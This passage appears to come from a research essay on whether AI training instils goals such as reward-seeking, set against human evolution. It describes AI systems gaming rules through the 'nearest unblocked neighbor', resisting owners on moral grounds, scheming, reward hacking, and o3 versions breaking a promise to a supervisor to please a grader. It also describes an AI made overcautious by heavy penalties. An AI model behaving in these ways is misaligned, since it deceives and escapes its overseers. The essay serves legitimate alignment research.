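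Carlsmith's main reservation is that developers will also want AIs that achieve long-term results, such as making money over ten years. Such an AI has a reason to look for the most profitable plan its rules don't block, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Suppose an honest business is worth 60 to the AI and there are ten ways to seize control of a market, each worth 100. If the developers attach a penalty of 500 to nine of them, the AI takes the tenth, even if the extra effort reduces its value to 95. Raising the penalty on the other nine to 5,000 makes no difference. The AI might also build a second AI, without its scruples, to lie on its behalf.

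A very heavy penalty can make an AI too cautious. If the AI counts a lie as a loss of 10,000, a statement with a 1% chance of being a lie carries an expected loss of 100, so the AI will stay silent rather than finish a task worth 50. Carlsmith therefore advises against absolute prohibitions and would also limit what an AI is able to do, so that it has few dangerous options.

The philosopher William D'Alessandro is more doubtful that duties would make an AI safe. In *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that an AI can be moral without being safe, or the reverse, and that an AI governed by a standard duty-based morality need not be especially safe. For example, if an AI accepts an ordinary duty to protect the innocent and believes its owners are about to do something terrible, that duty may give it a reason to resist them, even though its belief may be mistaken.

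D'Alessandro's conclusion counts against giving an AI a complete human morality and hoping that safety follows. It counts less against Carlsmith's approach, which is to have AIs refuse specific dangerous acts whether or not morality would forbid them. Carlsmith also grants that, if the usual argument about AI takeover is correct, an AI that perfectly met human ideals of duty and virtue could still find a permissible way to take over.

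Neither argument depends on the comparison with human evolution, so both would be just as strong if selection had left people with no aversion to incest. Carlsmith relies on the reasons that different motives give for seeking power, and on the fairly good behaviour of current models in new situations. He mentions natural selection mainly to point out that AI training is different. D'Alessandro's argument is about what moral theories permit.

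Carlsmith draws one useful lesson from human history. He thinks tests in the ancestral environment could have shown that people did not value reproductive fitness for its own sake. A tester could, for instance, have offered them an attractive partner known to be infertile, without waiting for the invention of contraception. Developers can similarly look for cases where a model's motives diverge from their intentions before those cases arise in use. The method fails if the model hides its motives from the tester, which ancient humans would have had no reason to do.

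### Whether models learn to pursue reward

A model that wants a good grade and a model that wants what its developers intended behave identically for as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and another authority, such as the developer, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

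grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the other authority does.

If the copies used the style in 80% and 30% of their programs, for example, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer's preference instead would have a negative gap. The researchers needed the opposing authority because a model that had only read that graders like a certain style might use it because the text had mentioned it, or because it assumed that users liked it too.

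They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. None of these versions had received safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its task without the tool. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

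| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Tests on other models give good reason to think the method measures what it should. The researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each model's gap favoured the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5.

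To run the same experiment on people, we would have to convince one group that natural selection favours early risers and another that it favours late sleepers, and then see whether either group changed when it got up. Hardly anyone would expect a large effect. People have known for decades how the Hutterites came to have so many descendants, and knowing it has not made them want to do the same. The late version of o3, by contrast, mostly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even if that meant breaking a promise. This is closer to having the selection criterion as a goal than anything in the human record.

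This still doesn't prove that o3 wanted reward for its own sake. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking to include pleasing a grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also allows that a model may seek reward on some kinds of task and not on others. For example, a model might think about graders when a task looks like its training and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

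*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes three possibilities. A model might want reward on the task in front of it, it might seek reward in order to gain power later, or it might perform well without thinking about the training process. Carlsmith calls the second kind of model a schemer. He put the chance of getting one at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train a goal-directed model that was somewhat better than humans and understood its own situation.

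Carlsmith also asked what would happen if selection acted on humans for far longer, and was unsure of the answer. His distinctions show why it is hard to say. Very long selection might produce people who wanted descendants above everything else, people who wanted something else but had worked out that they needed descendants to get it, or people who were simply fonder of babies. All three kinds would have large families, so counting their children wouldn't tell us which kind they were.

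Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who thinks training could plausibly produce reward-seeking should also take seriously a wider family of similar motives. For example, a model might want developers to keep and deploy it, and care about its score only because they look at scores. This would be like a person wanting to be the ancestor of a large clan, rather than wanting whatever evidence of that they can see today.

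### How variety in training might matter

For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small project on a different model casts little doubt on the o3 result, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make models seek reward.

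The variety of the training tasks could explain such a difference. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a single task that has a trick. It can practise the trick 1,000 times and never needs to think about the grader. If the 1,000 attempts are instead spread evenly over 100 tasks, each with a different trick, the model can practise each trick only ten times, but asking what the grader will reward may help in all 1,000 attempts.

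*Physics of RL* studies this idea with a simplified mathematical model. In the model, reasoning about reward can start out rare and still prevail over habits that earn reward without such reasoning, as long as training is varied enough. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the boundary between success and failure is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

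*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups.

A framework like this can help explain why reward-seeking spreads, but a trait can spread without being a goal. When the grader rewarded correctness, hint-following spread through Soubki and colleagues' models, but nobody would say that those models had acquired correctness as a goal. The evidence that a model has acquired its criterion as a goal comes from Højmark and colleagues, who changed the model's beliefs about the criterion and found that its behaviour changed to match.

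Human ancestors also led varied lives, and the question "what will give me more grandchildren?" would have applied everywhere, but they could rarely have answered it. A model can often make a good guess at what will earn its grader's approval. In this respect, approval is more like status than fitness. People also learn about status quickly, and selection does seem to have made them want it. So the human failure to pursue fitness is poor evidence that AIs will fail to pursue reward.

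### The comparison evolution never ran

The promise experiment doesn't establish that rules give way to drives. The late version of o3 readily broke its word, but the versions tested had not been through safety training, so we can't assume that there was a firm rule to begin with. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) report a more encouraging result. Following earlier work at OpenAI, they rewarded a model, GPT-OSS-20B, for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. After 100 training steps, it did better in subjects it hadn't trained on, and asking it to play a hostile character was less likely to make it behave badly. The effect was much weaker in other models. Good conduct learned through reward can therefore carry over to new situations, but these results don't show whether a goal concerned with outcomes would have carried over less well.

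To find out, researchers would have to train matched models on each kind of motive. They could start with copies of one language model that manages people's files. They would train some copies never to delete a file without permission, even when deleting one would save two others, and train other copies to preserve as many files as possible by any means, including deleting one to save two. Both groups would get the same number of training steps on the same kinds of task.

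Before changing anything, the researchers would check that each copy had learned the intended motive. A copy with the constraint should refuse to make one deletion to prevent two. A copy with the outcome goal should accept that trade and show no preference for saving the files itself over having someone else save them. The motives should also start out equally strong. If one group would give up a task worth 50 points to respect its motive and the other would give up only 10, a later difference between them might be due to the strength of the motives rather than their kind.

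The researchers could use contrastive documents to rule out another explanation. If copies from both groups started deleting files as soon as they believed the grader liked deletion, training had taught them to please the grader and had installed neither motive.

Next, all the copies would move to the same new conditions. In one version, a command called "archive" would erase files after a week. The researchers would then score each group in three ways:

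| What to score | Copies with the constraint | Copies with the outcome goal |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Do they refuse to archive once someone explains what the command does? | Do they still choose whatever saves the most files once they know the facts? |
| Act | How often do they delete or archive files without permission? | How often do they take steps to save files, including new ones such as making backups? |
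| Effect | How many files survive? | How many files survive? |

The copies need to be told the facts before their motive is scored, because a copy that archives files in ignorance has not lost its aversion to deleting them. It resembles the sibling who grew up apart and never received the cue. Suppose 90% of the copies in each group still had their motive, but only 60% of files survived with the constrained copies and 85% with the copies given an outcome goal. Someone who measured motive in the first group and file survival in the second would report 90% against 85% and conclude that rules last better. Using the same measure for both groups would show that they were equal in motive and that far more files survived with the outcome goal.

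Testing one change of conditions would not be enough, since another might favour the constraint. If the new system limited storage so that backups overwrote older files, the copies that made many backups might do the most damage. An experiment can test many conditions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The researchers would also need to repeat the training several times. With 300 trials, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six points, but two training runs with the same design may differ by more than that.

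Two additions would address problems in the human comparison. First, a constraint forbids something, whereas the supposed drive for fitness would have pushed people to do something, so the experiment needs copies trained to *perform* a certain act, such as recording every change, and copies trained to *avoid* a certain outcome, such as a full disk. Second, some copies from each group should go through further training in which ignoring their motive earns more reward, while others get no further training. This would test separately whether a motive lasts in unfamiliar conditions and whether it lasts when further training selects against it. If the constrained copies kept their motive more often in both cases, across many environments and several starting models, developers would have direct evidence that rules are more durable.
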